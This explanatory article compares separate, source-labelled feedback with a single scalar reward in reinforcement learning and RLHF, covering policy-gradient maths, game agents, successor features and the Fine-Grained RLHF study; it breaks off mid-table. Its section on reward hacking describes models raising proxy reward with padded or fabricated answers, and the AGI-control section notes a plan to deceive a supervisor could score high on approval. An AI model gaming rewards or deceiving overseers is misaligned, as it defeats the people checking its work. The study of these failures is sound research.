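# Separate, Source-Labeled Feedback Versus a Single Scalar Reward in Training AI Models

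## The question, and how training turns feedback into behavior

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn the result into a usable assistant, and much of that work relies on feedback. The model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. When the scores come from human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The feedback is usually a scalar reward, a single number for the whole answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, attributes the popularity of scalar rewards to their simplicity and how easily they fit into reinforcement learning.

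That one number is often computed from several scores. Suppose a user asks for a short Python function that removes duplicates from a list while preserving its order, and three evaluators score the model's answer. A test suite gives it 1 because the code works. A length check gives it 0 because it is too long. A human reader gives it 0.5 for clarity and comments that the variable names are confusing. The three scores make up a reward vector, and each entry is a reward channel. The training algorithm needs one number, so the developer combines the scores with an aggregation rule. Here the rule is plain addition, so the answer receives a reward of 1.5.

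Now take three more answers to the same request.

| Answer | Tests | Length | Clarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answer A is long but works. The shorter answer B is broken. Adding up each answer's scores gives both the same reward, and the total doesn't show which evaluator objected or include the remark about variable names. It is an empirical question whether a model generalizes better and exploits its reward less when training keeps these judgments separate.

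### What "separate" can mean

Developers can split feedback by aspect, with one score for correctness and another for brevity, each covering the whole answer. They can also split it by location, attaching judgments to particular sentences or steps. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one kind of scoring model trained on whole-answer labels and another trained on step labels. An outcome reward model learns from a single right-or-wrong label, which the trainer copies onto every token (word fragment) of the answer. A process reward model learns from a label of correct, neutral or incorrect at the end of each reasoning step.

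Feedback can also be kept separate by source, with each verdict recorded alongside the rater, program or AI judge that gave it. It can be a written critique that explains what is wrong with the answer and perhaps how to fix it.

These ways of splitting feedback are independent. Feedback can come from two sources on one aspect, as when two raters both score helpfulness, or from one source on several aspects, as when one rater scores five qualities. Wu treats source, format and granularity as independent dimensions, and describes "semi-scalar" models that output both a number and a critique. Experiments often change more than one dimension at once. Fine-Grained RLHF, which Wu lists among the variants of RLHF, divides feedback by both text segment and aspect, so a gain could come from either division.

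The effect of a source label depends on whether the model sees it. If only the trainer sees the label, the developer can reweight an unreliable rater, rescale a channel, or find out which evaluator the model has started to exploit, but the model still gets a number. If the label is part of the model's input, the model can learn to answer differently for different evaluators. That might keep it from blending conflicting demands, but it might also teach it to work out who is grading and tailor its answers to that grader.

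### From a score to a changed model

For the purposes of training, a language model is a policy: a rule that gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(x,y)].$$

The reward comes from outside the model, and nobody can differentiate a test suite or a human reader. The policy gradient gets around this by differentiating the probabilities instead. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient becomes an average that the trainer can estimate from sampled answers:

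$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes this answer more probable. The reward determines how far to move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. The evaluators' entire assessment of the answer therefore enters the update through one multiplier. The reward is not part of the model's input, so training on answer A does not show the model that the length check failed.

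Gradient estimates from a handful of samples are noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline, such as the typical score for that prompt, from each answer's score. The difference is called the advantage. Lambert shows that a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so an algorithm with one advantage per answer applies it equally to every token, including both the working loop in answer A and the padding around it.

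People cannot score every answer that a training run produces, which is why RLHF first fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to a stock of human comparisons. For each prompt, a rater has chosen one answer, $y_c$, and rejected another, $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability of being the chosen one, and the loss penalizes the reward model when it gives the rater's actual choice a low probability:

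$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the predicted probability is 73 percent and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the loss would be 1.31. Nothing but the difference enters. A rater who chose for accuracy and a rater who chose for warmth leave records of exactly the same form, and the reward model has to fit both on one scale.

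The classic algorithm for the next step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It takes several gradient steps on one batch of answers, with a guard against overshooting. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\big].$$

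With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20 percent more probable than it was, the objective goes flat and its gradient no longer raises the token's probability. A second network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, and the advantage $A_t$ is the reward that actually followed minus that prediction. Tokens can therefore have different advantages even if the reward is a single number given at the end.

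RLHF also penalizes drift. The full target is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The reason for the penalty is that a reward model is most trustworthy on text that resembles what its raters saw.

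Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. The trainer samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, gives the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and credits the method to DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper. For the four answers in the table, the sums are 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 0, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.06. Answer C gets an advantage of +1.41 and D gets −1.41. A and B both get zero, so training learns nothing from the fact that one of them works. The division also erases scale. Had the sums been 1.51, 1.51, 1.52 and 1.50, the advantages would have come out identical, though the answers would hardly have differed. Lambert treats this as a trade-off: dividing by the standard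 deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers score nearly alike, and some later variants leave the division out.

### Why splitting a sum changes nothing by itself

It is tempting to think that training on three channels must teach more than training on their total. With fixed weights $w_k$ and no normalization, it cannot. Write the total as $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$ and put it into the policy gradient:

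$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k w_k r_k\Big) \nabla \log \pi_\theta\Big] = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}\,[r_k \nabla \log \pi_\theta] = \sum_k w_k \nabla J_k.$$

The gradient of the weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the channel gradients. For answer A, one push of size 1.5 equals pushes of 1, 0 and 0.5 in the same direction. Computing the pushes separately and adding them produces the same update but takes more work.

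The identity still holds under some common refinements. Subtracting each channel's own average preserves it, since the averages add up to the average of the total. Dividing every channel by the standard deviation of the total also preserves it, because the factor is the same for all of them. PPO's clipping can break the identity if a developer clips each channel's objective separately. When one channel gives a token a positive advantage and another gives it a negative one, their objectives are flat over different ranges of $\rho_t$. This makes no difference on the first gradient step after sampling, when $\rho_t = 1$.

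Separating feedback can therefore help only by breaking a condition of the derivation or by changing the scores that go into it. The simplest way is to measure better. A rater who picks the better of two answers "overall" must weigh accuracy against tone, and the next rater will weigh them differently. A question like "is this sentence factually wrong?" leaves less to weigh, so the sum of three careful scores may be a better scalar than one holistic score.

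Each channel can also be normalized before the channels are added. This replaces the weight $w_k$ with $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of that channel within the group, so the effective weights change from prompt to prompt. The channels can also be combined nonlinearly. If length and clarity count only when the tests pass, say $R = \text{tests} \times (1 + \text{length} + \text{clarity})$, then answer A keeps its 1.5 and B falls to 0. In all of these cases, the policy still trains on one number per answer, and the separate channels affect only how that number is computed.

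Separate feedback can also affect training through larger changes to the algorithm. A separate value function for each channel may learn faster than one that predicts the total, because each has a simpler pattern to fit. This advantage would disappear if the value functions were perfect, since their predictions would add up to the total. Assigning credit to the sentence that contains an error, rather than to the whole answer, avoids penalizing the rest of the answer for it. Training can also use the content of written feedback. A score only multiplies the update, making the sampled answer more or less probable, but a model that reads "the variable names are confusing" can produce a revision, and training can then move it toward particular words that were not in the original answer.

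### The dispute over whether one number can express any goal

Researchers have long debated whether a scalar is enough even in principle. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a received scalar signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) made a different and bolder claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise in the service of maximizing reward. Its main example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program that received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, and still developed openings, tactics and a sense of territory in Go. The paper addressed conflicting aims only briefly, noting that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

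In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted combinations miss some solutions. Suppose three possible answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two channels. Whatever the weights, one of the lopsided answers beats the balanced one, so training on a weighted sum never favors the balanced answer. (A policy that alternates between the two lopsided answers averages 0.5 on each channel, so the loss matters only if each answer is important, not just the average.) They also point to strict priorities, where no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety, and to adaptation. An agent that has learned about every channel can adjust almost at once when the weights change, while one that has received only the total has no basis for adjusting.

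*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories. It proves that a scalar reward depending only on the latest experience can capture the goal if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Completeness means that every pair of options can be compared, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence means that mixing both options with the same third one never reverses the preference. Continuity means that for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is equally good. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, governs how much a preference shrinks when an extra step is added before both histories.

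Ordinary-sounding goals can fail this test. Strict priorities violate continuity, and constraints can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small constructed environment. To illustrate with the self-driving taxi they mention, suppose the goal is to be as fast as possible while keeping average safety above a threshold. A slow, safe plan is preferred to a fast plan that falls just short of the threshold. But if a coin toss decides between each of these plans and a third, very safe one, both mixtures may meet the threshold, and the mixture with the fast plan is then preferred. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to reject goals with incomparable or incommensurable values.

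Bowling and colleagues make the stronger formal argument, because both sides can accept their theorem. Defenders of scalar reward can call preferences that violate the axioms irrational, and critics can call the axioms too strict. But a scalar that ranks every outcome correctly can still be a poor training signal. Of the arguments from Vamplew and colleagues, the one about adaptation bears most directly on training, because it concerns what a learner can learn from the signal and not only what the signal can represent.

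### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while doing worse on what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes $r^*$ for the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy used in training. Hacking occurs when optimization shifts probability toward answers with a high $\tilde{r}$ and a worse $r^*$, such as padded answers that a reward model scores as if they were thorough. Experimenters usually detect it with a gold score, which comes from a more trusted evaluator and is not used in training. If the training reward rises while the gold score falls, the policy is hacking.

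The Proxy Compression Hypothesis holds that combining many criteria into one score gives the same value to very different behaviors, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, and that a strong optimizer then drifts toward whichever is easier to produce. This is a decent argument for keeping feedback channels separate, but only where at least one channel can detect the difference. If all the evaluators are misled by a confident tone, they will all reward it, even when their feedback is kept separate.

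Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking, although Wang and colleagues list it as a near-synonym. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the model learns the wrong aim because that aim fits the training data equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

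Success rates in this game are hard to interpret because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Splitting the reward by aspect would not have helped, because separate channels for touching the coin and reaching the end would have agreed in every training level. Changing the data did help. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement once just 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins. Another of their experiments suggests what an explanation might add. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. An explanation containing the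 word "line" would have made clear that the goal was the shape and not the color, which no score in training could have done.

A model may not use feedback even when it can observe it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert partner that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties, although it could observe its past reward. It had learned to imitate its partner, and nothing in training had required it to use the penalties.

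### What counts as better, and what makes a comparison fair

"Generalizes better" can mean three things. The weakest is performing well on new prompts of the same kind as those in training, as the CoinRun agent easily did on levels it had never seen. The second is performing well on prompts that differ from the training prompts, such as those with a different subject or language, or a coin in a different place. The third is holding up under heavy optimization, where the prompts may stay the same but longer training leads the policy to produce answers unlike any its evaluators learned from. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, cleaner attribute scores could improve accuracy on familiar prompts without delaying the point at which the policy starts to exploit the scores.

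A fair comparison also has to hold constant the quality of the evaluators, the amount of information in the feedback, the compute and time used, and the size of the training updates. A strong judge with a checklist will beat a weak judge with a thumbs-up for reasons unrelated to separation. One choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while three ratings on a five-point scale carry up to about seven, so a model trained on the ratings may improve merely because it received more feedback. Three reward models take more compute to run than one, and critiques take time to write and read. Changing how rewards are normalized can also distort the comparison, because it changes the size of the updates much as a new learning rate would.

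The cleanest way to compare the two formats is to collect the reward vector once and train two policies from it, one on the sum and one on the separate channels. Comparing five new attribute scores with an old preference model changes the evaluator, the amount of information and the format all at once, so a gain could come from any of them.

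## Separate value functions in game-playing agents

Video games come close to that clean comparison because a game's score often splits exactly into known parts. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and earns points by eating pellets, fruit and, briefly after each power pellet, the ghosts that normally kill her. Every point comes from one object, so a developer can log the reward for each object without adding an evaluator. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes HRA, an agent whose design relies on this split.

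Agents of this kind learn values instead of adjusting a policy directly. An action-value function $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting a reward $t$ steps later at only $\gamma^t$ of its size. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. In Q-learning, the standard method, each step of play moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

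$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. The agent then plays the action with the highest value. HRA splits the reward into parts, $R = \sum_k R_k$, and trains a separate value function, or head, for each one:

$$y_k = R_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\mathrm{HRA}}(s,a) = \sum_k Q_k(s,a).$$

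All the heads learn from every step, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum of values across heads. Each part is meant to be easier to predict than the total, which depends on every object in the maze. The value of one pellet depends on little more than where Ms. Pac-Man is and whether the pellet is still there.

### The fruit test and Ms. Pac-Man

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried HRA on a toy problem. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to collect five fruits, each worth 1 point, placed at random among ten possible locations. HRA had one head per location. They compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. The DQN used the same network as HRA but learned only from the total reward, and HRA clearly did better.

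Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a simpler target, which values each action as if the agent would move at random afterward. Because this target averages over the next actions instead of taking the maximum, the heads sum to exactly the function that a single value function would learn from the total reward. HRA did best with this target, outperforming DQN with either target. DQN did worse with it than with the ordinary one. HRA therefore outperformed DQN even when both methods were learning the same function, which suggests that the function was easier to learn in pieces.

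*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a supervised experiment with a similar result. The network was given 1,000 states of a 5 × 5 fruit grid along with their exact values, so exploration played no part. Fitting a sum of per-fruit values was easier than fitting the true optimal value, and training was faster still when the network had to output the per-fruit values as a list.

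The Ms. Pac-Man scores are much more striking. They come from two tests, one that always starts from the same position and one that starts from random points in a human's game.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier AI result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with raw pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

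A3C, a standard algorithm that learns from the total reward, trained on 800 million frames, and HRA trained on about 150 million. But HRA's developers extracted the position of every object from the screen and built close to 1,800 small value functions, each for reaching one location on one map. An object's value was the value of reaching its location times a weight set by hand. The developers also added a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a ghost, and bonuses for exploring. Giving A3C the object positions controls for only the first of these advantages, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from separating the reward.

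The developers also had to adjust how the agent combined its value functions. In an early version, scores climbed to about 10,000 and then fell with further training. When only a few pellets were left, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values, and the agent avoided danger instead of finishing the level. The developers fixed this by rescaling the point-earning heads and changing the ghost weight from −1,000 to −10. In a final experiment, they let the agent record and replay any sequence of moves that had cleared a level without a death. It reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display, but only by exploiting the game's fixed start. Van Seijen and colleagues say that this memory does not generalize.

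### Stalling between goals

HRA's weak point is the maximum in each head's target. Suppose an agent stands between two prizes, with one worth 1 on its left and one worth 0.8 on its right. Taking either prize ends the game. The agent can also wait, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Action | Left head | Right head | Sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
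| Wait | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.62 | 0.9 |

Each head's value for waiting assumes that the next move will be toward that head's own prize. These values add up to 1.8, but no single move earns more than 1, so the agent waits, finds itself in the same position, and waits again. More training won't help, because each head's estimates for its own prize are already correct.

Laroche and colleagues call such states attractors. With two prizes, the agent stalls whenever $\gamma$ is greater than the larger prize's share of the total, here 0.56. The agent can stall even if the prizes are unequal or the game continues after one prize, and adding randomness to its choices doesn't solve the problem. If three fruits lie two steps away in different directions, moving toward one takes the agent farther from the other two. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that move has a summed value of $\gamma + 2\gamma^3 = 2.36$, while bumping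 into a wall has a value of $3\gamma^2 = 2.43$, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall.

They observed the same behavior in Pac-Boy, a maze with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.4 produced nearly optimal play, but it also makes distant fruit almost worthless, so a little noise in the rewards hides its value. Valuing each action as if random moves would follow, as the Ms. Pac-Man agent did, also prevents stalling, but in Pac-Boy it made the agent avoid the ghosts too much to collect fruit near them.

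The third remedy is to update every head using the action that the combined agent would actually take:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s',a'), \qquad y_k = R_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s',a^+).$$

In the two-prize example, the agent would move left after waiting. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 to the left head and nothing to the right head, so the agent goes left at once. This method was nearly optimal in Pac-Boy after ten rounds of training and performed well despite noise. Laroche and colleagues prove that it reaches the optimal policy if every head has access to the full state, because the separate targets then add up to the ordinary Q-learning target. As with the policy gradient, exact calculation on the parts gives the same result as exact calculation on the total. The guarantee no longer holds if each head receives only its own part of the state, which is often the reason for splitting the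 problem.

### Explaining a choice

Separate value functions show why an agent prefers one action to another, even when they don't change its behavior. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) compare two actions by subtracting their values for each reward component. If braking beats coasting by 8 on speed and 3 on distance but loses by 5 on fuel, braking is preferred by a net 6. Because a long list of differences is hard to read, they also compute a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. In this example, that set contains only speed.

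Such explanations are accurate only if each head's values reflect what the agent will actually do, and HRA's don't. In a small grid world, the HRA agent stayed directly below a treasure and walked into the wall until time ran out. It did this because the head for gold bars gave extra value to any move that kept the episode going, as if the agent would fetch the gold next. When the update used the jointly chosen action $a^+$ instead, the agent learned the optimal route and its heads matched the true values almost exactly. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with this update, each head converges to the correct values when they are stored in a table.

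They then examined an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Its choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, the small hints that developers add to speed up learning, such as a bonus for getting closer to the landing pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected its choices, even near the ground. In the HRA version of the agent, some heads that could only receive penalties were predicting large positive values, an error the researchers traced to the optimizer. These were case studies for developers and did not include a controlled test of whether explanations lead to better agents. Still, both problems would have been very hard to spot in a single total.

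### Reusing what the agent has learned under new weights

Separate values have another use when the reward changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for a step as a list of measured features times a list of weights, $r = \phi \cdot w$. The features record what happened, and the weights record how much each event is worth. For a given policy $\pi$, the value then splits the same way:

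$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_{t+1}\,\Big|\, s,a\Big].$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi$ are the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. They do not depend on the reward weights $w$, so when the weights change, a single dot product of $\psi^\pi$ with the new weights gives the old policy's value under the new reward.

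Suppose an agent has learned one policy for collecting apples, with weights (1, 0), and another for collecting water, with weights (0, 1). The table lists the expected apples and water for each combination of first move and later policy.

| First move | Then the apple policy | Then the water policy |
|---|---|---|
| North | (8, 0) | (2, 3) |
| East | (5, 4) | (1, 6) |

On its own, the apple policy goes north and the water policy goes east. If both goods are worth 1, the four entries are worth 8, 5, 9 and 7, reading across the rows. The best choice is then to go east and follow the apple policy, which is worth 9, compared with 8 for the apple policy's own plan and 7 for the water policy's. If water becomes harmful, with weights (1, −1), the best choice is to go north and follow the apple policy, which is again worth 8. The agent has not trained on either new reward.

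Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalized policy improvement: in every state, take the action with the highest value under any stored policy. If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. They also bound how far it can fall short of the best possible policy:

$$Q^*_w - Q^\pi_w \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big).$$

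Here $w_j$ are the weights the agent has already trained on, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the stored values. The loss is small if the agent has already solved a similar task. But the bound is loose. If the weights change from (1, 0) to (1, 1), with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and exact stored values, it allows a loss of up to 20, even though no policy could earn more than about 14.

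In practice the method did much better than the bound guarantees. In one experiment, an agent collected objects in four rooms over 250 consecutive tasks, with the value of each object type changing every 20,000 steps. Successor features more than doubled the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had roughly doubled that of Q-learning. This held even when the agent had to learn the features from data on the first 20 tasks, so the gain did not depend on anyone labeling the reward's parts. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 target positions also improved on 8 others. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the 8 other tasks only changed the weights on quantities it was already tracking during training.

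The basic limit of the method is that it can't account for anything its features don't record. If one route in the apple example breaks a window and no feature records broken windows, no choice of weights will steer the agent away from it. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can express only approximately, which is different from covering rewards that depend on something nobody measured. It was still unclear which features would be useful for a wide range of later tasks when Ollivier (2025) took up the question in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*.

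### A proposal for steering advanced AI

Byrnes (2021), in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, suggests using separate values to supervise artificial general intelligence. A single value can show that a system rates a plan highly but not why. If developers correct a faulty reward, the learned values may also take a long time to adjust. Byrnes would keep one value output for each part of the reward and add them up to compare plans and train the policy. Developers could then see which rewards made a plan score highly, and could remove a reward they regretted by setting its weight to zero. They could also judge a plan by its lowest score, so that it would have to do well on every reward. Byrnes estimates that the method would add a few percent to the computation required. The post presents the idea as brainstorming and reports no experiments. Commenters pointed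 out that successor features already do much of this.

The theory of successor features also shows where the proposal is too optimistic. Byrnes expects that, once developers drop a channel, the system will calculate values "as if that component of the reward signal had never existed". But the remaining values are still estimates of what happens under the old policy, which was also trained on the dropped reward. Choosing actions by the new total improves on that policy but may not match a system trained on the corrected reward from the start. The policy's habits also take longer to change. Byrnes accepts this but argues that dangerous new plans would have to go through the value comparison. Channel labels also have limited use for interpretability, because a plan to help a supervisor and a plan to deceive one could both score highly on "approval".

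### Tests in changed environments

Successor features assume that the reward can change but the environment's dynamics stay the same. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by giving the agent a second set of weights for the dynamics. The test used a 3 × 4 grid in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. Agents trained on four combinations of slip rate and step penalty, then faced 620 combinations, nearly all within the range of the training values. A version of successor features without the dynamics weights chose the optimal action in 86.7 percent of states on average, compared with 93.6 percent for the new method. A variant that trained on different slip rates but only one step penalty still reached 91.3 percent, so most of the gain seems to come from modeling the dynamics. The agents also received the true weights for every new environment,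 which made the test easier.

In *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) tested whether agents trained on reward vectors handle new conditions better than agents trained on a single scalar reward. One of their environments was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose usual reward adds up forward speed, a bonus for not falling and a small term for effort. They trained some agents on that sum and others on the separate objectives, all in randomly varied versions of Hopper. In six test environments, several of the vector agents beat the scalar agent by a wide margin, even when scored on the summed reward that the scalar agent was trained on.

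This is the most direct evidence here that separation helps under changed conditions, but it has two weaknesses. A vector agent is a collection of policies for different weightings of the objectives, and Teoh and colleagues counted whichever policy scored best in each test environment. They gave the scalar agent an equal number of attempts, but repeating one strategy offers much less variety than choosing among many. The vector agents also trained on torso height, which the usual reward leaves out, and on slippery ground the best-scoring policy gave weight to torso height to stay upright. Some of the advantage may therefore come from measuring an additional objective.

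The vector agents were still far from robust. On a scale where 1 means matching the best known trade-offs for each environment, the top method scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.28 on a running robot and 0.07 on Super Mario Bros. Performance was negligible on a Mario stage held out of training, even though all of its visual features appeared in the training stages.

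## The Fine-Grained RLHF experiment with labeled errors

Before anyone can train a language model on separate rewards, someone has to mark what is wrong with its answers and where, whereas a game's score already comes divided among pellets and ghosts. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, hired people to mark errors in long answers to factual questions. They compared their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, with ordinary RLHF. Later work often refers to this study, though the model they trained, T5-large, has fewer than a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

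### What the workers marked

The questions come from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need a paragraph to answer. Each question came with relevant Wikipedia passages, so the task tested reading more than recall. Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered another 2,853 training questions, and fifteen screened workers marked three types of error in its answers.

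| Error type | Judged for each | Agreement between workers | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Incomplete | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

Workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so Wu and colleagues used these larger units. (A sub-sentence runs to the next comma or semicolon.) Workers called 75 percent of answers incomplete, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5 percent of the time, so the agreement on completeness is less impressive than it looks.

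For the baseline, the same workers compared four answers to each question, in all six possible pairs, without marking any errors. Both tasks took about six minutes per question but yielded different amounts of information. The error labels covered only one answer per question, though the workers also rewrote that answer to fix its mistakes.

### Three reward models, one reward per token

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each error type. The relevance and factuality models give a segment +1 if they predict it is free of error and −1 otherwise. The completeness model scores the whole answer and was trained on pairs of answers, like an ordinary preference model. For these pairs, a program rather than a person ranked sampled answers by how closely the passage sentences used in each one matched those used in the worker's corrected answer.

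The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $L_k$ is the number of segments that reward model $k$ scores, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else, so each segment's reward is given at its last token. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

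Suppose the question is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. This example uses the main experiment's weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The verdicts below are invented, and the example omits the drift penalty.

| Segment | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920, | +1 | | | 0.30 |
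| having once practiced law in Halifax. | −1 | +1 | | 0.20 |
| Arthur Meighen succeeded him in 1926. | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

Ordinary RLHF would put a single score on the final token. Fine-Grained RLHF spreads the feedback across the text, but it still adds the channels together when they fall on the same token, as they do at the last token here.

Hyperparameter tuning reinforced the difference in where the two methods place reward. PPO credits a token with later rewards that the value function failed to predict, shrinking them by a factor $\lambda$ for each token in between. Wu and colleagues tuned the methods separately and chose $\lambda = 0.95$ for Fine-Grained RLHF and 0.99 for the baseline. An unpredicted reward 50 tokens later therefore keeps at most about 8 percent of its weight in Fine-Grained RLHF and 61 percent in the baseline.

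### Results on long answers

The first three columns of results below come from the three reward models. ROUGE measures word overlap with a human-written answer.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 written answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
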